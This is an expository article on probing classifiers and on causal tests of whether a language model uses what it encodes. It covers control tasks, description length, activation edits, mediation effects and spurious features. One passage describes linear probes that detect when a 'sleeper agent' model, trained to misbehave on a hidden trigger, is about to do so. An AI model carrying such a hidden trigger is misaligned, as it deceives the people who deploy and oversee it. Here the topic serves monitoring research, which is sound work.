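# Combining probes with data manipulation to test whether a model's representations affect its performance

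## What a probe measures and what it leaves open

A probe, or probing classifier, is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of an input from a neural network's internal activations. The property might be the tense of a sentence, the part of speech of a word, or whether a statement is true. If the classifier does well on inputs it has not seen, the activations carry information about the property. A probe alone cannot show whether the network uses that information. To test this, researchers change the training data or the test inputs, or edit the activations directly, and then measure both how well a probe predicts the property and how well the network does its own task.

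In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces probing to work from 2015 on word embeddings, the fixed vectors that stand for words in a language model. Researchers developed the method because they couldn't tell what the vectors contained. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count probes among the most widely used tools for analysing what networks represent.

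### Hidden states and how to read them

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token, mixing in information from the other tokens. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. The standard small version of BERT, a model that learns by filling in missing words, has 12 layers, and each hidden state has 768 numbers.

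*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) uses the example sentence "the boy with the keys locks the door". With BERT's mask symbol in place of the verb, BERT has to choose between "locks" and "lock". An English verb agrees with its subject, here the singular "boy", even when the nearest noun is the plural "keys". The property to probe is therefore the subject's grammatical number, and the natural place to look is the hidden state at the verb's position, where BERT makes its prediction.

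The experiment then has four steps:

1. Collect labelled sentences. For subject number, Linzen and colleagues published a dataset in 2016 with more than a million sentences from Wikipedia.
2. Run each sentence through the network and save the hidden state at the chosen layer and position. The network stays frozen, meaning that its weights never change.
3. Train a classifier to predict "singular" or "plural" from the saved vector.
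4. Test the classifier on sentences held out from its training. The share it gets right is its accuracy. Repeating all this for each layer gives a profile through the network.

The simplest classifier is linear. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, used

$$p(\text{singular} \mid h) = \sigma(\theta^\top h + b)$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $\theta$ a vector of 768 learned weights and $b$ a learned constant. The function $\sigma$ squeezes the weighted sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Geometrically, the probe cuts the space of hidden states with one flat boundary and puts singular on one side, plural on the other.

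At the masked verb, the probe found no information about grammatical number before the first layer, because the mask symbol starts with the same vector in every sentence. Number then became steadily easier to read from the hidden state, which removed nearly all uncertainty about it by the middle layers. This shows that somewhere in roughly the first seven layers of BERT, information about number reaches the verb's position from the rest of the sentence.

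Belinkov's notation makes the moving parts explicit. The network $f$ maps an input $x$ to an output $\hat{y}$, here a sentence to a verb form, and it learned to do so from an original dataset $D_O$. Its hidden states at layer $l$ are $f_l(x)$. The probe $g$ maps $f_l(x)$ to $\hat{z}$, a guess at the property $z$, and it learns from a probing dataset $D_P$ of inputs labelled with $z$. The result of the experiment is

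$$\text{PERF}(g, f, D_O, D_P)$$

and all four arguments matter. Start with the probe. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on ELMo, an older language model, to find the word on which each word grammatically depends. From the same hidden states, a simple probe scored 89.0% and a probe with two hidden layers 93.9%. The network and its training data matter too: Belinkov cites work in which models needed less data to encode syntactic and semantic properties than commonsense knowledge.

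A probe's score also depends on the probing dataset, which is easy to overlook. In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) checked 17 such datasets and found that many test items also appear in the training data. In one standard part-of-speech dataset, looking up labels seen in training could settle 97% of the test items. After those items were removed, a linear probe scored 83% on BERT and 25% on a copy of BERT with random weights.

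Researchers also disagree about how powerful $g$ should be. A nonlinear probe, usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), has one or more hidden layers, so it can draw curved boundaries. The argument for linear probes is that a classifier too simple to compute much itself can succeed only if the vector already encodes the property in an accessible form. But a network may store a property in a form that no flat boundary can separate. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered syntactic structure better than comparable linear ones in several languages, so a failed linear probe does not show that the property is absent. A successful one is also hard to interpret, because it can succeed on a rich nonlinear mix of input features, most of whose variance is unrelated to the property, according to *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*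 (2026).

The choice of probe often matters less in practice than the argument suggests. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) reports that MLP probes raised accuracy on the models it compared but did not change the ranking of the models or how accuracy rose and fell across layers.

### Why accuracy alone misleads

Belinkov asks whether a probe accuracy of 87.8% is high or low, which can't be answered without a point of comparison. One obvious comparison is a network with untrained weights. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe tagged parts of speech with 96.6% accuracy from ELMo's second layer, and with 96.3% accuracy from a version whose layers above the word vectors had never been trained. Taken at face value, this means that training those layers barely improved the probe's accuracy.

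Hewitt and Liang suspected that probes were memorising words. To test this, they built a control task with the same form as the real task but meaningless labels. Part-of-speech tagging gives each word in a sentence one of 45 tags. For the control, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave it to every occurrence of that word, whatever the context, so "keys" might always be tagged as an adverb. Because these labels don't depend on grammar, a probe can do well only by recognising each word from its hidden state and remembering the tag.

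On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. An MLP with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the MLP could have come close to its score by memorising alone. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between real and control accuracy "selectivity". Canby and colleagues point out that research on editing hidden states uses that word for something else, so "control gap" is a safer name. The gap was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the MLP.

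Comparing layers by control gap instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but the second layer had the larger control gap (31.4 points versus 26.0). In Hewitt and Liang's explanation, word identity is easier to recover from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and probes on that layer rely on it.

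In "the boy with the keys", every probed position holds the same mask symbol, so a random label per probed word would be one label for the whole dataset. A sensible substitute is a random label for each subject noun, so that "boy" might count as plural in every sentence. In general, the control should destroy the property while keeping the shortcut that might explain the score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this with hidden states from a model's written reasoning. Its probes predicted which states would work when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well just by reading position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The real probes still scored higher than the control in both models tested, by about 0.26 on average in Qwen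 2.5 7B and 0.28 in LLaMA 3.1 8B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

Control tasks assume that success on random labels comes from the probe alone, which *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.5% on a random-label control, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The objection is reasonable because the random labels are a function of word identity, which hidden states encode. Control accuracy therefore reflects both the probe's capacity to memorise and how easily it can tell words apart.

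### Counting the effort in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced probe accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. With $K$ possible labels and $n$ examples, a code that ignores the hidden states takes $n \log_2 K$ bits. If a probe can predict the labels, Alice can use fewer bits, because a label to which the probe gives probability $p$ takes only $-\log_2 p$ bits.

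Bob needs the probe too, and the online code handles this without ever sending its weights. Alice sends a first block of $t_1$ labels at full price. Both of them train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until the data run out. The total is

$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{B} \; \sum_{j \in \text{block } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_b(z_j \mid h_j)}$$

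where $B$ is the number of blocks, $p_b$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before block $b$, and $h_j$ and $z_j$ are the hidden state and the property label of example $j$.

This made-up example has 800 sentences, two labels (singular and plural) and two layers. To keep the sums easy, we assume the probe gives every correct label in a block the same probability.

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Layer A: probability | Layer A: bits | Layer B: probability | Layer B: bits |
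|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 0.50 | 100.0 | 0.50 | 100.0 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.80 | 32.2 | 0.55 | 86.2 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.90 | 30.4 | 0.70 | 102.9 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.95 | 29.6 | 0.95 | 29.6 |
| Total | | | 192 | | 319 |

Encoding the labels without a probe would take 800 bits. The probes for both layers end up equally good, so final accuracy would not separate the layers. But the code for layer B is 127 bits longer, because its probe needed more examples to become accurate. The shorter code for layer A means that grammatical number is easier to extract from that layer.

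Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, which explicitly includes the probe's weights in the description length, and its results largely agreed with those of the online code. On ELMo's word-embedding layer, accuracy was higher for the random control labels (96.3%) than for real parts of speech (93.7%), so it was misleading as a measure of what the layer encodes. The online code correctly gave a longer description length for the control labels (302 kilobits) than for the real ones (173 kilobits). Across ten probe settings at that layer, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight and description length in none.

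Ray Choudhury and Kalra doubt that description length is necessary. Once they had removed the memorisable test items, ordinary probes separated trained from random networks in most of their datasets. They suggest that the similar accuracies for trained and random networks, which motivated description length, came largely from repetition in the data. They limit this claim to the datasets they studied, especially the large ones. Checking for repeated items takes little effort and is worth doing anyway. Description length is still useful when two layers or two networks reach the same accuracy, because it measures how much training a probe needs, which a cleaned test set does not.

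### Encoded and used

A property is encoded if a probe can recover it from the hidden states, and used if changing its representation changes the network's output. Showing that a property is encoded does not show that it is used, because once the hidden states $f_l(x)$ have been computed, the network's output $\hat{y}$ plays no part in training or scoring the probe. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes on small networks trained on parity (whether a count is odd or even) scored at least 99.97%, while control probes with shuffled labels stayed at 50%. These results rule out memorisation by the probe, but they do not show whether the network uses parity.

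Inferring from a probe's failure that a network does not use some information is safer than inferring use from a probe's success. A network cannot use information that its hidden states lack, so Lasri and colleagues call extractability a necessary but not sufficient condition for use. But a probe can miss information that is present, and *Excess Separability* (2026) treats a negative result from a linear probe as weak evidence of absence.

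For some purposes, such as monitoring, it is enough to know that a model encodes a property. Barez and colleagues describe linear probes that detect when a "sleeper agent", a model trained to misbehave on a hidden trigger, is about to misbehave. The probes score above 0.99 on the same scale, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A claim about how the network reaches its answers requires more evidence, because there are three ways a probe can succeed on a property the network doesn't use.

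The probed property may correlate with something else that the network does use. In ordinary text, the subject and the noun nearest the verb often have the same number. If a network chose verbs by copying the number of the nearest noun, a probe could still predict subject number from its hidden states better than chance, but the network would choose the wrong verb after "the boy with the keys". To guard against this, Canby and colleagues trained the probes that served as judges in their study on sentences selected so that the two numbers were statistically independent.

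It is also possible that later layers do not use the property. Hidden states contain information left over from earlier processing, and a probe can detect this as readily as information that later layers use. A hidden state can also encode the same property in more than one form. Lasri and colleagues distinguish a functional encoding, which the network uses, from a spurious one, which a probe can read but the network does not use. A probe learns whichever form best separates its training labels.

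Finally, the probe may have learned the task on its own. Suppose the hidden state at the verb's position kept a complete record of the words in the sentence. A strong enough probe, given enough examples, could learn to find the subject and work out from its form whether it is singular or plural, even if the network had never computed this. Control tasks and description length were designed for this problem. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) matches control tasks to a probe's capacity to memorise and description length to the effort the probe needs. Neither method protects against a correlate or a leftover, because both kinds of property can have a wide control gap and a short code without affecting whether BERT picks "locks" or "lock".

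## The causal chain from data to representation to performance

Training data affect a network's output in steps. Training turns the data into weights. When an input arrives, the weights of the lower layers turn it into a hidden state, and the weights of the higher layers turn that hidden state into an output. With $D$ for the training data, $\theta$ for the weights, $x$ for the input, $h$ for the hidden state and $\hat{y}$ for the output, the chain is

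$$D \rightarrow \theta, \qquad (x, \theta) \rightarrow h, \qquad (h, \theta) \rightarrow \hat{y}$$

The model's weights determine both what the hidden state encodes and what the later layers do with it, so a change to the training data can alter both.

### Interventions and do-notation

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value from outside the system and lets its effects follow. This is easy to do directly in a neural network. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes setting some activations to new values and then running the rest of the network forward as usual.

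Judea Pearl's do-notation distinguishes intervening from observing. The expression $p(\hat{y} \mid h)$ is the distribution of outputs among inputs that produce the hidden state $h$, while $p(\hat{y} \mid do(h = h'))$ is the distribution after we overwrite the hidden state with $h'$. The network that copies the number of the nearest noun still tends to output "lock" when its hidden state encodes a plural subject. But if we overwrite only the encoding of subject number, the output verb stays the same.

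In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use this distinction to sort claims about language models. They call a property "decodable" if a probe can recover it, and reserve "encodes" for information the model uses.

### Changing the data, the input or the hidden state

The earliest place to intervene is the training data. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) do this by taking a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, and editing some of the documents it would have seen next. They then train it on the edited documents and compare the result with the original model at the same training step. For example, to test whether a model learns the capital of France from documents that mention both "Paris" and "France", they would edit those documents so that the names no longer occur together.

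Any systematic difference between the two models is an effect of the edit. As Nadkarni and colleagues point out, the edited feature need not be the only cause of the behaviour, and the effect can be real even if the behaviour persists. Retraining is expensive, so *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) instead estimates such effects from observational data. These estimates depend on causal assumptions that a controlled change would not need.

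The problem with retraining is that it can change every weight and so alter many representations at once. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) studied induction heads, components that continue repeated patterns. If "A B" has appeared earlier in the text and "A" appears again, these heads raise the probability of "B". The researchers used small models from the open Pythia family and estimated which training samples contributed most to forming the heads. They then removed or duplicated those samples, at most 10% of the total, and retrained. Removing the samples delayed the heads' formation and duplicating them sped it up, while the same changes to random samples had little effect. In-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt, improved when the heads formed sooner and weakened when they were delayed.

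Chen and colleagues call this direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. We think the retraining result is weaker evidence than that. The influential samples were full of repetition, such as LaTeX and XML code, and repetitive text might also teach a model to use its context in ways that don't involve induction heads. The experiment shows that the data affected both the heads and the ability. Showing that the data affected the ability through the heads would require a further intervention on the heads themselves.

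Changing a trained network's input doesn't change its weights. If we replace "the boy with the keys" with "the boys with the keys" and BERT switches from "locks" to "lock", its output depends on the noun we changed. With enough pairs, we can attribute the dependence to grammatical number rather than to something specific to the word "boys". But the new noun also changes hidden states throughout the network, so the test doesn't show which of them carried the information to the verb, or how the network learned to respond this way.

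Editing a hidden state leaves the training data, weights and input unchanged, so any change in the output must come from the edit. This is the most direct test of whether a trained network uses a representation. It cannot show which data produced the representation, since networks trained on quite different text could respond to the edit in the same way.

Edits also give limited evidence about the network itself. Joshi and colleagues note that a successful edit identifies one path that can change the behaviour, and other paths may do the same. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) raise the related problem that if removing property A and removing property B have the same effect on the output, we can't tell from the experiment which one explains the behaviour. An edit can also miss part of its target or damage other properties, so its completeness and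 selectivity need separate checks.

### Total and mediated effects

By changing the data and also editing the hidden state, we can ask how much of the data's effect passes through one representation. This is an indirect effect, as defined in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001). In Pearl's example, a drug gives some patients a headache, they take aspirin for it, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug's total effect includes everything that follows from taking it. To isolate the indirect effect, we would withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken on the drug.

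With people this is usually impossible, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, pointed out that a network doesn't have this problem, since one can run the same input as often as one likes. In their worked example, the prompt is "The nurse said that" and the outcome is the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she":

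- With "nurse", the probabilities are 3.1% and 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14.
- With "man" in place of "nurse", they are 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1.
- The total effect is the proportional change, $13.1/0.14 - 1 \approx 92.6$.

To measure the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt, set selected neurons to the values those neurons take when "man" replaces "nurse", and calculated how much the ratio changed. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls this kind of swap an interchange intervention.

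Joshi and colleagues are more cautious about such claims. They argue that saying what a particular run would have produced requires a model of how the underlying variables interact, which swapping activations does not provide. Much of the disagreement depends on what the edit is meant to represent. Running the input again with new values answers a question about a particular set of activations in a deterministic network. If the question is about a property such as gender, the answer also depends on whether the edit changed that property and nothing else.

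The same definitions apply when researchers change the training data instead of the prompt, which is easiest to study when a known process generates the data. Let $Y(D, r)$ be the performance of a model trained on data $D$ when the representation under study has the value $r$, and let $r(D)$ be the value that training on $D$ gives it. For a change from $D$ to $D'$, the losses are

$$\text{total} = Y(D, r(D)) - Y(D', r(D'))$$

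$$\text{mediated} = Y(D, r(D)) - Y(D, r(D'))$$

The mediated effect changes only the representation and leaves the rest of the original model in place.

### An example with two routes

Suppose a model's output is $0.6r + 0.3u$, where higher is better. The variable $r$ is how strongly the hidden state encodes the probed property, and $u$ is everything else that feeds the output. In the original model both equal 1, so the output is 0.90. Retraining on changed data lowers $r$ to 0.2 and $u$ to 0.7. It also makes the later layers depend less on $r$, lowering its weight from 0.6 to 0.4. The output is now $0.4 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.29$, a total drop of 0.61.

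How much of that drop went through $r$? To answer this we need two more outputs, one from each model with the other model's value of $r$:

| | $r = 1$ | $r = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original model (weight on $r$ 0.6, $u = 1$) | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Retrained model (weight on $r$ 0.4, $u = 0.7$) | 0.61 | 0.29 |

Retraining by itself gives only 0.90 and 0.29. The other two numbers require an edit to the hidden state, and a full combined design aims to fill in the whole table. (With real networks this is harder than the arithmetic suggests, because two separately trained models may encode the same property in different directions.)

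Lowering $r$ in the original model reduces performance by $0.90 - 0.42 = 0.48$. Restoring $r$ in the retrained model raises it by $0.61 - 0.29 = 0.32$. In both cases $r$ changes by 0.8, but performance changes by 0.6 per unit of $r$ in the original model and 0.4 in the retrained model. The change in $u$ does not affect the gap, since $u$ stays constant along each row.

Both numbers are legitimate measures of the mediated effect. The original model would lose 0.48 if only its representation got worse, and the retrained model would gain 0.32 if only its representation recovered. The usual names for these, as in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, are the pure and the total natural indirect effect, respectively. But papers on language models don't always say which one they mean. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis*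 (2022) notes that its own "natural indirect effect" is the total version, while Vig and colleagues used the pure one. In our example, one paper could correctly report that $r$ carries 79% of the drop and another that it carries 52%.

The part of the effect that does not go through $r$ also has two values. Retraining lowers performance by 0.29 with $r$ held at 1, and by 0.13 with $r$ held at 0.2. Pearl's theorem implies that the correct sums are $0.48 + 0.13$ and $0.32 + 0.29$, which both give 0.61. Adding 0.48 to 0.29 gives 0.77, which is 0.16 too much. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, call this excess the mediated interaction. It arises when the treatment changes how much the mediator affects the outcome. In one of their medical examples, acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer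 only while the reflux continues. In our example, the training data determine how much $r$ affects performance. If retraining had left the weight at 0.6, both values for the part that goes through $r$ would have been 0.48.

The interaction can even hide an effect completely. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* recounts an example of a drug that activates a protein and then attacks a disease together with it, where neither works alone. Similarly, new training data might cause a model to encode a property and also train its later layers to use it. Writing the property into the original model would then have no effect on performance, because that model's later layers don't use it, but erasing the property from the retrained model would remove the whole improvement. It is therefore worth making the edit in both models.

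### Needed for learning or relied on after training

Retraining a model on data in which a property is no help shows whether a model can learn the task without it, whereas editing a trained model's hidden states shows whether that model relies on the property now. For example, a model might use subject number to choose verbs even though another model, trained on data where that didn't work, could learn to use other cues. The second model's success would not show that the first one ignored subject number.

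*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) investigated both questions in a small two-layer network. Each input contained two labelled images from different classes, followed by another image from one of those classes. The labels were assigned at random in each sequence, so the network had to look up the answer in its context. Eight attention heads in the second layer learned to do this, and the trained network was 99.99% accurate.

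Removing any one of these heads from the finished network made almost no difference, except for the strongest, Head 3, whose removal lowered accuracy by about 1%. Yet when the researchers turned off every second-layer head except Head 3, the network still scored 98%. It also did well with only one of several other heads left on. The heads did the same job, so the others could make up for the loss of any one. A single edit that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't rely on the thing removed.

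To find out what the network needed to learn the task, Singh and colleagues controlled activations throughout training, a method they call clamping. They trained the network from scratch with only one second-layer head active, and repeated this for each head. Every version learned the task almost perfectly, though more slowly than the full network. So learning the task didn't require Head 3, even though the finished network could get most of its accuracy from that head.

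Reliance can also fade during training. The first-layer heads can influence the output without going through the second layer. Cutting this route in the finished network lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, but at earlier checkpoints the route was helping to reduce the loss. Editing only the finished network would not reveal that earlier contribution. However, the checkpoints don't show that the network needed the route to learn. Testing that would require cutting the route throughout training.

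The timing of measurements also matters. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, models trained without the influential samples eventually formed induction heads about as strong as those in models trained on those samples twice. The researchers describe the samples as necessary for the heads to develop, but the samples mainly affected how soon the heads appeared. Someone who compared the models only early in training would wrongly conclude that the samples were essential.

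## Fine-tuning data that makes a property useless or misleading

Fine-tuning can change what a network learns from without using much compute. Researchers take a network pretrained on a large body of text and train it further on a smaller dataset for one task. They can build that dataset so that a chosen property can't help with the task, or so that it helps on most examples and misleads on the rest. A probe then shows whether the network still encodes the property, and tests on selected inputs show whether its answers depend on it.

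### Training on a single tense

A common argument for probing was that if a network encodes tense after learning a task, the task probably needs tense. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this argument in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* using natural language inference, where a network reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither.

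They started from MultiNLI, a standard dataset with 392,702 training pairs, and kept only the pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense. That left 69,652 pairs. Since every sentence has the same tense, tense can't help a network tell entailment from contradiction. They built two more datasets in the same way, one with 102,452 pairs whose subjects are all singular and one with 43,178 pairs whose objects are all singular. They called these control datasets. (Hewitt and Liang's control tasks are different, because they change the probe's labels and leave the network alone.)

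For comparison, they trained a second set of networks on random MultiNLI samples of the same sizes. The simplest network was a bag-of-words model, which adds up the vectors of the words in a sentence. The others were LSTMs, an older design that reads a sentence word by word. All the networks started from pretrained GloVe word vectors.

The probe predicted tense with 82.4% accuracy from the bag-of-words model trained on ordinary pairs, and 82.2% from the one trained only on past-tense pairs. Chance was 50%. The two scores were 76.6% and 75.7% for subject number, and 75.5% and 74.4% for object number. The largest drop across all four network designs and three properties was 2.6 points. Memorised verbs and nouns don't explain the scores, because the relevant words in the probe's test set did not appear in its training set.

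If the task didn't cause the model to encode tense, the pretrained word vectors probably did. To test this, Ravichander and colleagues repeated the training with random vectors in place of GloVe. On the full MultiNLI data, the probe's accuracy for tense in the bag-of-words model fell from 83.7% to 60.1%, so most of the tense information the probe detected came from pretraining the word vectors. The remaining information didn't depend on whether tense was useful for the task. With random vectors, the probe scored 61.3% on the model trained on ordinary pairs and 61.4% on the one trained on past-tense pairs.

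They also built an artificial task in which they knew exactly what information was relevant. The premise and hypothesis were strings of letters, and the premise entailed the hypothesis if both began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. They then inserted the letter *c* at a random position after the first letter in a random half of the strings, so it was irrelevant to the answer. An LSTM learned the task perfectly, and a probe of its hidden states was 90.3% accurate at detecting whether a string contained *c*. Smaller networks did the task just as well but encoded less of this noise. Networks probably encode it because training doesn't penalise keeping unneeded information unless capacity is limited.

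Penalising the network for encoding *c* didn't remove it either. In a further experiment, the researchers trained a classifier to detect *c* alongside the network, and trained the network to make that classifier fail. The classifier did no better than chance, but a new one trained on the finished network detected *c* with 94.5% to 100% accuracy, depending on the strength of the penalty. A network trained to hide a property should therefore be tested with a new probe, rather than the one it was trained against.

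### What a constant property cannot show

These experiments are good evidence that a probe can score high on a property the task doesn't need. But we can't tell from the matching scores whether the ordinary MultiNLI model used tense. It might have used tense on some pairs while the past-tense model did not, and the probe would have scored about the same on both. So we can't treat the comparison as one between a model that used the property and a model that didn't.

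A constant property is also different from an irrelevant one. A network trained only on past-tense sentences never has to learn to ignore tense, so if it were later given a pair with mixed tenses, its answer might well depend on the difference. On the past-tense test pairs, the bag-of-words model scored 60.3% when trained on the control dataset and 57.6% when trained on ordinary pairs. This confirms that a model can do this version of the task without having learned from contrasts in tense, but the control dataset can't be used to test the version where tense varies. The experiment with the letter *c* does let the irrelevant property vary, but only in artificial strings.

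Past-tense sentences probably also differ from the rest in topic and style, so the two models' training data may have differed in more than tense. The rules for labelling tense agreed with the labels in an established probing dataset 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably got through the selection.

The biggest limitation of keeping a property constant is that it then can't help predict the answer, so the experiment doesn't show which features a network will use when several are predictive. Real datasets usually contain several such features, some more reliable than others.

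### Spurious features and target features

Classifiers built on BERT often answer that "the lawyer followed the judge" entails "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences contain the same words. In the MultiNLI training data, 90% of the pairs with this kind of overlap are labelled "entailment". *UNMASK* (2026), which tests for shortcuts in text classifiers, found that word overlap had the largest causal effects of the features it identified in MultiNLI, shifting predicted probabilities by 11 to 15 percentage points on average. Yet probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT's hidden states with over 90% accuracy. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) set out to explain why a network would rely on the weaker feature when it also encodes the better one.

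Lovering and colleagues simplified the problem to one target feature $t$, which always determines the correct label, and one spurious feature $s$, which usually occurs together with $t$ but doesn't determine the label. One of their tasks was to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. The target feature was whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature was whether the noun just before the verb is singular. Adapted to the sentence about the boy and the keys, the four possible combinations are:

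| | Noun before the verb is singular ($s$ present) | Noun before the verb is plural ($s$ absent) |
|---|---|---|
| Verb agrees ($t$ present): grammatical | Both: "The boys with the key lock the door" | Target-only: "The boys with the keys lock the door" |
| Verb doesn't agree ($t$ absent): ungrammatical | Spurious-only: "The boys with the key locks the door" | Neither: "The boys with the keys locks the door" |

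If the training data contain only "both" and "neither" examples, the two features predict the label equally well, and the data give no reason to prefer either. Spurious-only examples break the tie, because in them $s$ is present and the sentence is wrong. The amount of evidence against the spurious feature is therefore the spurious-only rate,

$$\text{spurious-only rate} = \frac{|D_{s\text{-only}}|}{|D|}$$

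where $D$ is the training set. If 2 of 10 training examples are spurious-only, the rate is 0.2.

The hypothesis was that how much of this evidence a network needs depends on how easy the two features are to extract. To measure this they used Voita and Titov's minimum description length (MDL). Relative extractability is the ratio

$$\frac{\text{MDL}(s)}{\text{MDL}(t)}$$

A harder feature takes more bits, so a ratio above 1 means that the target feature is the easier one.

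The first tests trained a small LSTM on sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was always whether the sequence contained a 2. The easiest target feature was whether the sequence contained a 1 (0.29 kilobits, a ratio of about 1.26), and the hardest was whether the first and last numbers were the same (398 kilobits, a ratio of about 0.001). The training set had 200,000 sequences, and the researchers replaced between 0% and 50% of them with spurious-only examples.

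With the easy target, the network made no errors on spurious-only test sequences once 0.1% of the training examples (200 sequences) were spurious-only. With the harder targets, it kept relying on the number 2 until the rate was much higher. When the target was a match between the first and last numbers, it still made mistakes even when spurious-only examples were a large part of the data.

The second set of tests used English sentences, generated from templates, with 20 pairs of target and spurious features. For each pair, Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned several pretrained models at spurious-only rates from 0% to 50%, and recorded the lowest rate at which a model's F-score exceeded 0.99. Across the 20 pairs, the rank correlation between this rate and relative extractability was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa (a later version of BERT), −0.67 for T5, −0.50 for GPT-2 and −0.58 for an LSTM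 with GloVe vectors. The models therefore tended to need fewer spurious-only examples when the target feature was easier to extract relative to the spurious one. For some pairs with an easy target, they did the task correctly without any such examples.

### How far extractability explains use

The correlations are impressive, but Lovering and colleagues let every weight change while they computed the description length, instead of freezing the network. Their "extractability" therefore measures how quickly the whole network can learn to detect a feature, which isn't quite what a probe measures.

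In the English experiments, they estimated $\text{MDL}(t)$ by training a classifier to separate "both" from spurious-only examples, because target-only sentences are hard to generate. A fine-tuned model has to learn the same distinction to stop relying on the spurious feature, so the result partly compares two measurements of how fast the same network learns the same thing. The result is still informative, because the ratio also includes the difficulty of the spurious feature and usually predicted behaviour better than the difficulty of either feature alone. But it is weaker support than it first appears for the idea that a frozen probe can predict which features a model will learn to use.

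It is also unclear what counts as using the target feature, because without target-only examples in training, two rules fit the data equally well: "the verb agrees" and "the verb agrees and the noun before it is singular". A model that learned the second rule would make no errors on spurious-only sentences but would still depend on the spurious feature. The researchers could test for this in the number sequences, where all the networks learned to recognise the target when the spurious feature was also present, but not when the target appeared alone. The English test sets had no target-only sentences.

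The same ambiguity appears in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from a score for what it writes instead of from correct labels. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews. The model was rewarded for positive text when the prompt contained a target feature and for negative text when it did not. In one task, the prompt began with a rating out of ten. The target feature was a rating above 6, and the spurious feature was the word "review" before the rating.

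Again, models needed more spurious-only training examples when the target was harder to extract. With the easiest targets, they earned a high reward on spurious-only prompts whatever the training data. In the other tasks, they needed spurious-only rates of 1%, 5% (the rating task) and 50%, in order of increasing difficulty. On target-only prompts, more spurious-only training examples helped in the rating task, but in most of the others the models didn't learn to respond to the target by itself. Cruz and colleagues suggest that these models may have learned to treat the combinations they saw as separate cases. In the hardest task, a high spurious-only rate also lowered the reward on prompts with both features, possibly because the model had learned to write negative text every time. The results cover only successful training runs, because the researchers left out those in which the model failed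 on prompts with neither feature.

Lovering and colleagues state that they have not shown that a feature's extractability causes a model to use it. Showing this would require making a feature easier or harder to extract while keeping its relation to the task the same. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) comes close to this with models that learn the same kinds of facts in two languages and process text one character at a time. In one version, one language was in upper case and the other in lower case, so every character revealed the language. In another version, both were in lower case, so a model needed many characters to identify the language. Models in the second version were consistently better at transferring what they had learned from one language to the other.

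This supports a causal role for extractability. However, changing the case also means the languages are written in different characters and so share no input vectors. That could make transfer harder even if the model never represented which language it was reading.

### Debiasing the data and retraining the output layer

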